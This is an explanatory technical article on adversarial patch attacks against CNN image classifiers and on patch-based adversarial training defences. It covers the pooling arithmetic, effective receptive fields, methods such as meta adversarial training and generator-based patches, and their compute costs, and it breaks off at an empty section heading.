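# What patch-based adversarial training changes in how CNNs weigh local image regions

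## How one image region can decide a CNN's prediction

An adversarial patch is a small, visible region of an image whose pixels have been optimized to make a neural network misclassify the whole image. Patch-based adversarial training defends against such patches by training the network on images that contain them, while optimizing new patches against the network as it changes. Most of the controlled experiments on image classifiers date from 2019 to 2021, and they show that the defence helps, but less clearly why. A network trained this way might use more of the scene, limit what any one region can contribute, or merely ignore patterns that resemble its training patches. Distinguishing these possibilities requires understanding how an image region influences the prediction.

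### Classifiers, patches and attackers

An image classifier takes an array of pixels and returns one score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A convolutional neural network (CNN) computes the scores in layers. Each layer slides small filters, often 3 by 3, across the output of the layer below, and each filter responds wherever its pattern occurs. The output is a feature map, a grid over the image with a list of numbers, called a feature vector, in each cell. The grid gets coarser in deeper layers. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network used in many of the experiments, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a final feature map of 7 by 7 cells.

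Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the attack with a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table. A CNN named VGG16 classified the photograph as a banana with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker lying on the table as well, the same network returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. To make such a sticker, the attacker solves

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big],$$

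where $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$ after a rotation or rescaling $t$, and $\hat y$ is the class that the attacker wants. The average runs over many images and many locations, so the result is a universal patch, one that fools the network on most images. An image-specific patch comes from the same kind of search on a single image. That is an easier problem, and a much smaller patch can solve it. As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which fooled the networks far less often than the optimized patch. Covering part of the scene, or adding a toaster to it, therefore does not explain the effect.

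How well an attack works also depends on what the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. It defines a black-box attack as one where the attacker has little or no such knowledge, though they may be able to submit images and see the system's answers. Brown and colleagues tried both. For the white-box attack, they optimized a patch on five networks and tested it on the same five. For the black-box attack, they optimized a patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth.

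For a defended network, the important case is the adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is fully specified, using everything known about that defence. One early patch defence tried to locate and remove the patch, and another smoothed suspicious pixels before classification. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) recounts that both broke once attackers included the defence's extra step in their optimization.

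### The class score as an average over locations

After the last convolutional layer, a classifier has to turn its grid of feature vectors into one score per class. Older networks passed the whole grid through further, fully connected layers. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed something simpler, global average pooling, which replaces each channel of the last feature map by its mean over all locations. ResNets do this and then apply a single linear layer. The score of class $y$ is then

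$$F_y = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\cdot w_y + b_y,$$

where $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the grid, $f_{ij}$ is the feature vector in cell $(i,j)$, $w_y$ is the list of weights for class $y$, and $b_y$ is a constant bias. The product $f_{ij}\cdot w_y$ is large when the feature vector is long and points in the direction of the class weights.

Averaging and weighting are both linear, so averaging the vectors and classifying the average gives the same class scores as classifying each cell separately and averaging the scores. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this to draw maps of the image areas behind a prediction. Their maps show the region contribution, $f_{ij}\cdot w_y$, which is the amount one location of the last feature map adds to a class score before the division by $hw$ that applies to every location.

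Averaging doesn't limit how much any one cell can contribute. Suppose that 48 of 49 cells each contribute 1 to "banana" and nothing to "toaster", while the remaining cell contributes 50 to "toaster". Toaster wins, 50 to 48, although banana would have won a majority vote among cells, 48 to 1. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) examined the region contributions of ResNet-50 on attacked images and found that patches tend to work this way, by producing extremely large local values for the wrong class.

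However, average pooling cannot be the whole cause of the weakness, because VGG16, the network in the banana demonstration, ends in fully connected layers rather than average pooling. Pooling is better thought of as the case where we can write the mechanism down exactly.

### Why the effect stays near the patch

In principle, a patch anywhere in the image can alter every cell of ResNet-50's last feature map, although the discussion so far has assumed that it controls one cell and leaves the others unchanged. Each cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, measures 483 by 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image.

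In practice, most of the theoretical receptive field has little influence on the feature. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) defined the effective receptive field as the part of the input with a non-negligible influence on a feature, and they measured influence by how much the feature changes when a pixel changes slightly. The effective field is small because pixels near the centre reach the output along more paths than pixels near the edge. In a row of five pixels with two layers of filters three pixels wide, the middle pixel reaches the output along three paths, its neighbours along two, and the end pixels along one. With more layers, the counts approach a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers. The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the effective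 share of it shrinks as networks get deeper.

The proof needs simplifying assumptions, such as the same filter weights in every layer, but in simulations the effective field grew with depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Luo and colleagues also found that the effective field depends on training as well as architecture. In a network for labelling street scenes, with a theoretical field 505 pixels wide, the effective diameter grew from about 100 to about 150 pixels during ordinary training.

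Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, built on this result to explain the large local values. Write $\tilde f_{ij}$ for the feature vector of the clean image and $f^*_{ij}$ for the change that the patch causes. The pixels differ only inside the patch, so the change in a cell is roughly its effective receptive field, summed over the patch's pixels. It must therefore fall off like a bell curve with distance from the patch. Now consider how much change a successful attack needs. If the weights of the true and target classes have equal length and stand at right angles, a change that points in the best possible direction shifts the margin by $\sqrt2$ times its own length. The attack then succeeds only if

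$$\sqrt2\sum_{i,j}\lVert f^*_{ij}\rVert > \sum_{i,j}\lVert \tilde f_{ij}\rVert .$$

The total change has to reach about 71% of the total length of the clean vectors. Because the change is concentrated, its peak has to be much higher than if it were spread evenly across the cells. Yu and colleagues calculated that, for a patch covering 5% of the image and the effective receptive field they measured in ResNet-50, the largest change in any cell should be at least 2.2 times the mean length of the clean vectors.

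This is an estimate, not a strict bound. It assumes that the clean vectors align perfectly with the true class, which overstates what the patch has to overcome. It also assumes that the patch's changes align perfectly, which overstates what the patch achieves. These two errors have opposite effects, and the calculated bound held for 99.2% of the tested images from ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

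The ratio also grows through the network, averaging 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 at the ends of ResNet-50's four stages. Yu and colleagues calculated these figures from the mean change at the patch's centre instead of the largest change, because the early maps are noisy. They then built a defence that clips oversized feature vectors. The derivation covers only universal patches, since it assumes that the change hardly depends on the image underneath.

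Xiang and colleagues put more emphasis on how far the damage spreads. For each image, they optimized a patch covering 3% of the area, running 500 steps at each of five random locations and keeping the best result. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.9% of the ImageNet images with these patches. When they classified each cell separately, 59.9% of the predictions were wrong on clean images and 84.4% were wrong on attacked ones, so the patch corrupted about a quarter of the cells, many more than it covered.

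The two results are more compatible than they first appear. A cell whose top classes are nearly tied flips after a small change, so the number of flipped cells is a poor guide to where the large changes are. The changes are also concentrated only in a relative sense. The peak of 2.2 is about 3.1 times the average of 0.71, so the total change across the 7 by 7 map equals that of about 16 cells changed at peak strength. In ResNet-50, a cluster of cells around the patch changes the prediction, with the largest changes at its centre, so it is a simplification to describe one giant vector outweighing 48 others.

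### When a prediction survives

Pooling makes it possible to state when a patch fails. Let $t$ be the true class and $r$ a rival, and let $m_{ij} = f_{ij}\cdot(w_t - w_r)$ be the margin in one cell, the amount by which that cell favours the true class. Let $P$ be the set of cells that the patch affects, and let $B$ be the most by which the patch can make one of those cells favour the rival instead. The division by $hw$ applies to every term and drops out, and the biases are usually small enough to ignore. The true class stays ahead of the rival if

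$$\sum_{(i,j)\notin P} m_{ij} \;>\; |P|\,B .$$

The left side is the margin from locations outside the patch, and the right side is the most the patch can add to the rival. The prediction is safe only if the inequality holds for every rival class and every patch position.

If four cells of the same 7 by 7 map are patched and each of the other 45 has a margin of 1, the margin outside the patch totals 45. Each patched cell must then contribute more than 45/4 = 11.25 to the rival, and nothing to the true class, to change the prediction. This threshold falls sharply as the patch affects more cells. If it affects 16, only 33 remain outside, and a little over 2 per affected cell is enough.

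Some networks have a ceiling $B$ by design. Metzen and Yatsura proved a version of the condition for a network in which every cell gives each class a score of either 0 or 1. No patched cell can then favour the rival by more than 1, so the outside margin only has to exceed the number of cells within the patch's reach. In the example, the margin is 45 and the number of cells is 4. They also kept the number of cells low by giving the network very small receptive fields. An ordinary ResNet has no such built-in ceiling, so researchers have to estimate $B$ by attacking it. An attack gives only a lower bound on $B$, because a better patch might add more, so the strength of the attack matters a great deal in judging a defence.

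Training can protect a prediction by raising the total margin outside the patch or by lowering the total an attacker can reach inside it. Suppose an attacker can bring each of the four patched cells to 15, for a total of 60, while the 45 outside cells have a margin of 1 each, for a total of 45. The attack succeeds. If training raises the outside margin to 1.4 per cell, the outside total becomes 63 and the attack fails. If training instead lowers the patch's maximum to 11 per cell, the attack totals 44 and also fails. Accuracy under attack is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used alone to tell which change took place. Measuring whether contributions grew or shrank overall is not enough either, because doubling all the class weights would double both totals and leave the prediction just as vulnerable.

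The margin is also spread unevenly across real images, so the patch's position determines how much of it lies outside the patch. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, slid ready-made universal patches across ImageNet images in two-pixel steps. Two 50-by-50-pixel patches, each covering about 5% of the image, had at least one successful position on 84% and 94% of the images that ResNet-50 otherwise classified correctly. At random positions, the same patches succeeded 39% and 32% of the time. Placing them over the object, using a separate segmentation network, raised this to 46% and 36%, as one would expect if the object's cells hold much of the margin. The best-position figures need some caution, because a search over thousands of positions will also catch images that were already close to an error. Even 10-by-10-pixel patches had a successful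 position on about 70% of the images.

This accounting is exact only at the last layer. Each region contribution belongs to a cell of the last feature map, and the vector in that cell is computed from a wide area of the image through dozens of nonlinear layers. The cell at the dog's position may carry information about the grass and, on an attacked image, about the patch. In principle, a patch can affect all 49 cells in ResNet-50, which leaves no outside margin, so for such a network the condition is an approximation that relies on the effective receptive field being small. There is no equally simple sum for earlier layers or for the pixels themselves. Researchers have to estimate an image region's contribution with an attribution map, and different methods can give different answers.

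## How networks are trained against optimized patches

Patch-based adversarial training penalizes the network for misclassifying patched images, and gradient descent changes the weights to lower that penalty. Raising the margin outside the patch can lower it, and so can limiting what the patch can add, so what the network learns depends on the patches in its training images. Researchers have produced those patches in quite different ways.

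### The training objective

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, wrote down an objective that fits most of the other methods with small changes. Let $x$ be an image with true class $y$, and let $f$ be the network with weights $w$. The patch consists of its colour values $\delta$ and a mask $m$, which is 1 at the patch's pixels and 0 everywhere else. The patched image is $(1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the patch replaces whatever was underneath it. The loss $L$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Training then solves

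$$\min_w \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{m,\delta} L(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta;\, w),\, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x; w),\, y)\big] \Big\}.$$

For each image, the inner maximization searches for the patch and position that most raise the loss. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the patches this search finds. The second term is the ordinary training loss on clean images, which Rao and colleagues included to preserve clean accuracy.

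This attack is untargeted, meaning it lowers the probability of the true class without favouring any particular wrong class. The sticker of Brown and colleagues, by contrast, was designed to make classifiers predict "toaster". An untargeted search is the natural default because the defender usually doesn't know which class an attacker will want.

Researchers cannot solve the inner maximization exactly for a deep network, so they take a limited number of gradient steps and train on the best patch they find. The loss on that patch is only a lower bound on the worst possible loss. A network can therefore reduce its training loss either by becoming harder to fool or by making harmful patches harder to find in a short search.

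### One training step

Rao and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small relative of ResNet-50, from scratch on two datasets of 32-by-32-pixel images. They used 50,000 training photographs in 10 classes from CIFAR-10 and 35,600 training images in 43 classes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Their patch was an 8-by-8-pixel square, which covers 6.25% of the image and has 192 adjustable colour values.

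Each step starts with a batch of 100 images, of which 50 stay clean. In the version with random placement, each of the other 50 receives a square of random colours at a random position. The network classifies the patched image, and backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss for every colour value in the patch. The update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\delta + \epsilon\, m\odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

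Each update uses only the sign of the gradient, so every colour value in the patch moves up or down by the same amount $\epsilon$, however small its gradient. The mask restricts the update to the patch. Clipping moves any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit, so the result is still a valid image. The colours can otherwise change by any amount, since an adversarial patch doesn't have to be inconspicuous. The search makes 25 such updates and keeps the version with the highest loss, which may not be the last.

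The optimizer updates the weights only after this search, taking one gradient step to lower the loss on the 50 patched and 50 clean images. The patches for the next batch start again from random colours. Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, takes about five million short searches, each aimed at one image and the network's current weights. The network almost never trains on the same patch twice, but the patches may still have a lot in common because the same procedure produces them all. The network could therefore still learn to ignore a certain type of pattern.

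### Where the patch may go

Rao and colleagues kept the central 10 by 10 pixels free of patches because they assumed that the object's essential features lie there and wanted the true label to remain correct after patching. A patch that covered most of a small object would leave too little visible to classify it reliably. Without the patch-free centre, accuracy dropped significantly, even in occlusion training with random colours.

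The rule leaves a border 11 pixels wide, which contains 336 of the 625 possible positions for an 8-by-8 patch. The rule also makes the results harder to interpret. No training patch covers the middle of the image, so a network could lower its loss partly by relying more on the centre. That would help against patches in the border but not against a patch on the object itself.

Within the border, Rao and colleagues compared four ways to choose the position:

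- Fixed placement puts every patch at the same spot near the top left, three pixels from both edges.
- Random placement draws a new position for each image and keeps it during the 25 updates.
- Random location optimization starts at a random position. After each colour update, it tries a shift of two pixels in one random direction and accepts the shift if the loss rises.
- Full location optimization tries all four directions after each update and takes the one with the highest loss, or leaves the patch where it is if no shift raises the loss.

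The search moves the patch by trial and error because a mask of zeros and ones gives no useful gradient for position. Each trial needs another forward pass through the network, so the random version adds one pass per update and the full version adds four.

Patch position is optimized because some places in an image are much more vulnerable than others, as Kimhi and colleagues' search on ImageNet showed. With random placement, a network is rarely trained on patches in the worst positions. Location optimization finds these positions more often, but its search is greedy, so a patch can get stuck where every two-pixel shift lowers the loss, even if a much more damaging position exists on the other side of the image. Full location optimization produced the most robust network on CIFAR-10, but on GTSRB it did no better than the random version.

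### Finding the position before the pattern

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) proposes Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), which trains networks on small adversarial rectangles and splits the inner maximization into two stages. DOA is meant to defend against attacks that someone could carry out with a physical object, such as adversarial eyeglass frames or stickers on a stop sign. Adversarial training against faint changes spread over the whole image defended poorly against such attacks, with accuracy below 40% under strong eyeglass attacks.

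The first stage uses a plain grey rectangle to find where to place the patch. In the exhaustive version, the algorithm slides the rectangle over the image in steps of 5 pixels for faces and 2 pixels for traffic signs, runs the network at each position, and keeps the position with the highest loss. With 5-pixel steps, a 70-by-70 square has 961 positions in a 224-by-224 image, each of which requires a forward pass.

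The gradient-guided version needs less computation. It computes the loss gradient at every pixel of the clean image once and adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle. A large sum means small changes in that area affect the loss strongly. The algorithm then tries the grey rectangle only at the highest-scoring positions (30 for faces, 10 for signs).

The second stage keeps the rectangle's position fixed and fills it using signed-gradient steps, bringing the pixel values back into the allowed range after each step. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). For the faces, Wu and colleagues used either 30 steps of size 8 or 50 steps of size 4, on a colour scale from 0 to 255. Both are enough to turn mid-grey into any other colour.

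The face experiments used a variant of VGG16 and photographs of 10 people from the VGGFace collection, with 3,178 images for training and 470 for testing. The rectangles measured 100 by 50 or 70 by 70 pixels, about 10% of the image. The sign experiments used a small CNN with three convolutional layers and images of 16 types of US traffic sign from the LISA collection, with 3,509 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. The sign rectangles measured 10 by 5 or 7 by 7 pixels, about 5% of the image. The stop-sign attack was tested on only 40 images.

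DOA can place its rectangles over the centre of the image. Wu and colleagues show examples in which the rectangles cover the eyes and the upper lip, and they acknowledge that this makes the faces harder for a person to recognize too. Because DOA often covers the most informative region, it should push the network to rely on the rest of the face more than Rao and colleagues' training does.

Li and Ji (2021) objected in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* that the worst position for a grey rectangle may not be the worst position for the optimized pattern. The survival condition for pooled networks shows why. A grey rectangle mostly removes evidence for the true class, so DOA's first stage finds the position where it removes the most. An optimized patch also adds evidence for a rival class, and the first stage doesn't measure where it can add the most. DOA may therefore train the network on strong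 occlusions more reliably than on the strongest patches.

### Why universal patches are harder to train against

The methods so far optimize a new patch for each image. A physical attacker often needs a universal patch, because a printed sticker has to work in scenes that the attacker can't predict. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, defined the corresponding risk as

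$$\rho_{\text{uni}}(w) = \max_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y,r}\big[L(f(F(x,\xi,r); w),\, y)\big],$$

where $F$ pastes the universal patch $\xi$ into image $x$ at a random position $r$. The maximum now stands outside the average. For image-specific patches, a few gradient steps on one image are a reasonable attempt at the inner maximization. For a universal patch, each candidate has to do well on average over all images and positions, so a good search takes many steps over many images. The best patch also changes whenever the weights change, and so in principle the whole search has to start again after every training step.

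Image-specific training should in theory also protect against universal patches, provided the search finds each image's worst patch. That patch raises the image's loss at least as much as any universal patch does, so the average worst-case loss over images is an upper limit on the universal risk. A short search that starts from random colours can miss strong patterns that a long universal attack later finds. In the experiments of Metzen and colleagues, image-specific training with five updates per patch gave almost no protection against universal patches.

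Early defences trained networks on a set of universal perturbations that was computed in advance or updated only occasionally. Metzen and colleagues point out that the network can easily overfit to such a set. The alternative is to approximate the search for universal perturbations with a method that takes little enough compute to run at every training step.

*Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) introduced one such approximation, originally for faint perturbations of the whole image. It keeps a single perturbation throughout training. Each iteration takes one descent step on the weights and one signed ascent step on the perturbation, so the perturbation improves gradually while the network changes. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) explains that each iteration needs only one backward pass, so the method takes little more computation than ordinary training. The method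 also caps each image's loss, because the perturbation could otherwise raise the average loss by making the network extremely wrong on a few images while leaving most unaffected.

Because this approach uses only one perturbation at any time, the network can learn to resist that perturbation and its recent versions but remain vulnerable to very different ones.

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) proposed a compromise between image-specific and universal search. Shared adversarial training divides each batch into groups and optimizes one perturbation per group. With groups of one image, this is ordinary adversarial training. As the groups get larger, each perturbation has to work on more images, and the average loss becomes a tighter upper bound on the universal risk. But the search still starts from scratch in every batch, so it depends on finding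 a strong perturbation in a few gradient steps.

### Meta adversarial training

Metzen and colleagues designed meta adversarial training (MAT) to avoid both problems. It stores many patches instead of one and starts each search from a stored patch instead of random colours. They call these meta-patches because the method learns good starting points for a search rather than finished attacks.

Before training, the algorithm creates 1,000 meta-patches and gives each a permanent target class. It assigns the classes in turn, so with 200 classes there are five patches per class. The different targets are meant to stop all the patches from converging on the same weakness. Each patch starts as a real training image of its target class, shrunk to the size of the patch. Each also has a permanent step size $\alpha$, drawn between 0.0001 and 0.1 so that every order of magnitude is equally likely. Five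 updates at the largest step size can move each colour value by half of the full range, while five at the smallest hardly change the patch. The algorithm can therefore search widely with some meta-patches and make fine adjustments to the starting image with others.

For each training image, the algorithm draws five random combinations of meta-patch and position, and it selects the one with the highest loss. Starting from the selected meta-patch $\Xi$, it makes five signed-gradient updates towards the target class:

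$$\xi^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\xi^{(k)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\xi L(f(F(x,\xi^{(k)},r); w),\, y_{\text{target}}))\big), \qquad \xi^{(0)} = \Xi.$$

The minus sign appears because a targeted attack lowers the loss for the target class, while an untargeted one raises the loss for the true class. The network then trains on the image with the finished patch $\xi^{(5)}$ and the correct label. Finally, the stored patch moves part of the way towards the finished one:

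$$\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi + \sigma\,\xi^{(5)}, \qquad \sigma = 0.25.$$

This last rule comes from REPTILE, an algorithm for learning starting points that need little further training. All five updates use the same image and position, so the finished patch fits that image too closely to be universal. The stored patch keeps only a quarter of the change. Over many images, changes that help on only one tend to cancel out, while changes that help on many accumulate. If several images in a batch use the same meta-patch, the rule uses the average of their finished patches.

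The other methods are special cases of MAT. When $\sigma = 0$, the starting points never improve, as in ordinary adversarial training. With one stored patch, one update and $\sigma = 1$, MAT becomes universal adversarial training.

For classification, Metzen and colleagues trained a ResNet with eight residual blocks from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes. The patch measured 24 by 24 pixels, about 14% of the image, and was placed at random up to 26 pixels from the centre. Unlike in Rao and colleagues' experiments, it could cover the object, and the weight updates used only patched images. MAT retained 53% accuracy under the strongest universal attack they tried, compared with 2% after standard training. They also trained YOLOv3, an object detector, on the Bosch Small Traffic Lights dataset, with patches that covered 0.45% of the image and never overlapped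 a traffic light.

They also ran the older methods in the same setting. Universal adversarial training used one stored patch and a step size of 0.01, and shared adversarial training used one patch for all 128 images in a batch and a step size of 0.2. They didn't tune these step sizes extensively, so part of MAT's advantage may come from the step sizes.

### Replacing the search with a generator

Training a second network to produce patches directly can also speed up the inner maximization. *Vax-a-Net* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2020) took this approach because universal attacks like that of Brown and colleagues can take several minutes per patch. Its generator turns random numbers and a target class into a 64-by-64-pixel patch in less than a second. The algorithm cuts the patch into a circle, rotates it by up to 45 degrees, scales it to between 1% and 25% of the image area, and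 pastes it at a random position. The generator never receives the image, so its patches have to work on many images.

First, Gittings and colleagues trained the generator for 500 epochs against a frozen classifier, until about 80% of its patches produced the target class. After that, the two networks took turns in each batch. The generator learned to make the classifier return the target class $c$. The classifier learned from a loss with three terms:

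$$L_f = \mathbb{E}\big[J(f(\hat x), y) + J(f(x), y) + 2\,J(f(v), c)\big],$$

where $J$ is the cross-entropy, $\hat x$ is the patched image, and $v$ is a genuine image of the target class. The last term closes off a shortcut. If the patches always aim at "wallaby", a classifier could resist them by never predicting "wallaby" at all, and this term penalizes it for doing so.

They applied the method to three networks that others had trained on ImageNet: VGG-19, Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. They tested the networks on patches optimized with Brown and colleagues' method, which they had not used in training. When the patch covered 10% of the image, VGG-19 classified 4.1% of the images correctly before the defence and 41.0% after it. The share of images that it assigned to the attacker's target fell from 91.0% to 5.3%, but it still assigned more than half of the images to other wrong classes.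 Some of these mistakes are ordinary errors, since the undefended network misclassifies about 31% of clean images, and others may occur because the patch hides part of the image.

These patches were optimized on the defended VGG-19 itself, which classified 41.0% of images correctly. It classified 64.2% correctly when attackers optimized the patches on the original network and transferred them, so the defense protects less once attackers have access to the new weights. Larger patches did more damage, and the defended network classified only 14.7% of images correctly when a patch targeted it directly and covered 25% of the image.

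Gittings and colleagues concluded that the network had learned real robustness, rather than just how to ignore a specific group of patches, because the defence worked against two attacks not used in training. However, the test patches targeted the same ten classes as the training patches. Patches for one class often resemble exaggerated versions of its objects, so the test and training patches may have looked more alike than the difference in method suggests. Varying the number of target classes in training from 1 to 50 had little effect on accuracy.

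Another test used 126 photographs of objects from 47 classes with a printed "potpie" patch on or near them. The original network classified 84 of the photographs as "potpie" and 9 correctly, while the defended network classified 5 as "potpie" and 71 correctly. In attribution maps for one photograph of a shark with a "wallaby" patch, the original network's evidence for "wallaby" was concentrated on the patch, and the defended network's was not. This single example can't show whether the difference is typical.

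The generator of Li and Ji does receive the image. It first encodes the image as a list of features, and two output layers then turn these features into a pattern and a pair of coordinates. To place the patch, the method shifts it by fractions of a pixel and interpolates between neighbouring pixels. The loss then changes smoothly with the coordinates, so the generator can learn positions by gradient descent, where Rao and colleagues had to try shifts one at a time. The adversarial training objective is

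$$\min_{T}\max_{G}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(T(x^{\text{adv}}),\, y)\big],$$

where $T$ is the classifier, $G$ is the generator, and $x^{\text{adv}}$ is the image with the generated patch. The maximization is now over the weights of one generator for all images, and no longer over a separate patch for each image.

Li and Ji used the same selections of faces and signs as Wu and colleagues, with 70-by-70 patches on the faces and 7-by-7 patches on the signs. They also used VGG-19 on a subset of ImageNet. Against 300 steps of the eyeglass attack, their training reached 94.9% accuracy on the faces, compared with 85.9% for DOA with exhaustive search. Against 1,000 steps of the stop-sign attack, it reached 94.6% compared with 90.8%, a difference of one or two of the 40 test signs. On ImageNet, with patches covering 5% of the image, it reached 53.2% compared with 50.6% for DOA.

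The comparison supports optimizing pattern and position jointly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of doing so, because Li and Ji trained for 1,000 epochs on the faces and 5,000 on the signs, whereas Wu and colleagues had trained DOA for 5. Li and Ji's tests of the attack itself isolate the effect of position better, because they compared learned and random positions with the same generator. Position seems to matter most when the patch is small. On the faces, learned positions raised the success of a patch covering 1% of the image from 35.4% to 46.3%, but raised that of a patch covering 10% only from 96.5% to 99.5%.

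A generator returns one patch per image without further optimization, and its patches may become less effective as the classifier changes. The classifier could then do well in training because the generator is weak.

### Learning a distribution of positions

Location optimization returns one position per image, but there may be several bad ones. Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, tried a fixed pattern at every position on 100 photographs of faces and found that the successful positions formed clusters. The clusters also overlapped between different face-recognition networks. Their method, DOPatch, therefore searches for a probability distribution over positions. It keeps the pattern $P$ fixed, for example as a cartoon sticker, and solves

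$$\max_{p(\theta)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\big[L(x, P, \theta) - \lambda \log p(\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ contains the horizontal position, the vertical position and the rotation of the sticker. The first term favours positions that fool the network. The second is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, and it prevents the distribution from shrinking to a single point. Wei and colleagues represented $p$ as a mixture of five bell curves so that it could cover several clusters, and they trained a network to predict the centres and widths of the curves from the image. During adversarial training, this network and the classifier take turns, and the classifier learns from clean images and from stickers at positions drawn from the distribution.

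Tests of DOPatch used photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and attacks that searched for the worst position of a sticker. With the face-recognition network FaceNet, the strongest attack succeeded on 6.0% of images after DOPatch training. The same attack succeeded on 83.0% after standard training, 31.4% after training with randomly placed stickers, and 15.4% after training with Li and Ji's generator. With a second network, ArcFace, random placement was nearly enough, reducing the attack's success from 53.2% to 2.2%. DOPatch reduced it to 1.4% and Li and Ji's method to 0.9%. The benefit of a learned distribution thus depends a lot on the network.

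DOPatch doesn't optimize the patch's colours, so it is closer to occlusion training with adversarially chosen positions than to patch-based adversarial training in the strict sense. It can therefore show only the effect of position, not whether a network resists the large feature values that an optimized pattern produces.

### Generating universal patches incrementally

Universal patches take especially long to optimize against object detectors, which have to find and label every object in a scene. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) needed 49.4 hours to optimize one patch against the detector YOLOv5 with the usual method. Their alternative, incremental patch generation, works on small random subsets of the data. Each image has the same small chance of being included, so a subset holds about 550 images. The algorithm optimizes the patch on that subset for 200 epochs and saves it. It then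 draws a new subset, resets the learning rate, and continues from the saved patch.

This process produced 25 patches in 112.6 hours, about 4.5 hours each. They were slightly weaker on average: the detector missed 60.0% of objects, compared with 66.9% for the conventional patch. When Lee and colleagues plotted the detector's internal features, the new patches were more spread out than the conventional ones, which they took as a sign that the new patches exploit a wider range of weaknesses.

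For adversarial training, they pasted 50 such patches into images from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and trained on equal shares of patched and clean images. The inner maximization takes place entirely before training, so the patches don't change as the detector learns. Metzen and colleagues had warned about this arrangement.

On the patches from training, the share of missed objects fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. Lee and colleagues then optimized new patches against the trained detector, and it missed 58.8% of objects. They read the remaining improvement of about three percentage points as a gain in the detector's inherent robustness, but the more obvious reading is that the detector had learned to handle the 50 training patches and little else.

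Even the 16.2% figure calls for some caution. On images with familiar patches, the trained detector scored 0.755 on a standard measure of detection quality, far above the 0.468 it scored on clean COCO images. Adding a patch shouldn't make detection easier, so the test may have included training images, in which case familiarity with the images, as well as the patches, contributed to the result.

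## What the training costs in compute and clean accuracy

Patch-based adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because the network has to process each patched image many times before learning from it once. This extra computation is unavoidable, but the amount varies a lot between methods. In most experiments, the training reduces accuracy on images without patches only slightly or not at all.

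### Counting passes through the network

In ordinary training, each image needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. A search with $K$ gradient steps adds $K$ more pairs of passes. If a forward pass costs $c_f$ and a backward pass costs $c_b$, then, as Metzen and colleagues set out, one training step on a patched image costs

$$(K+1)(c_f + c_b),$$

which is $K+1$ times the cost of an ordinary step.

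Rao and colleagues ran 25 search steps on 50 of the 100 images in each batch. The search took 50 × 25 = 1,250 pairs of forward and backward passes, and the weight update took another 100, for a total of 1,350. Ordinary training needs 100, so their training took about 13.5 times as much computation. Patching every image would have taken 26 times as much as ordinary training.

Testing patch positions doubles the number of forward passes in the search for random location optimization and multiplies it by five for full location optimization. Total computation rises by less than that, because these tests need no backward pass. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, as it usually does, training with random location optimization takes about 18 times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with full location optimization takes about 30 times as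 much.

These multiples are calculated, and real running times can differ. Metzen and colleagues timed meta adversarial training (MAT) on Tiny ImageNet, using a single Tesla V100 graphics processor. Standard training took about 11 hours and MAT took about two days, or 4.4 times as long. MAT makes five search steps, so the formula gives a multiple of at least six. The measured multiple is possibly lower because the search needs gradients only for the pixels. Software can therefore skip the gradients for the weights, which account for roughly a third of the computation in each pair of passes. This would lower the calculated multiple to 4.3 for MAT, and from 13.5 to about 9 for Rao and colleagues' random placement.

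MAT took only an hour longer than ordinary adversarial training with the same number of steps. The full version compares five combinations of patch and position before each search. Those five extra forward passes per image should take well over ten hours, so the measured time may belong to a simpler version that picks one combination at random. Starting from stored patches raised accuracy under the strongest universal attack from 6% with ordinary adversarial training to 48% with the simpler version and 53% with the full version.

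### More positions or more steps

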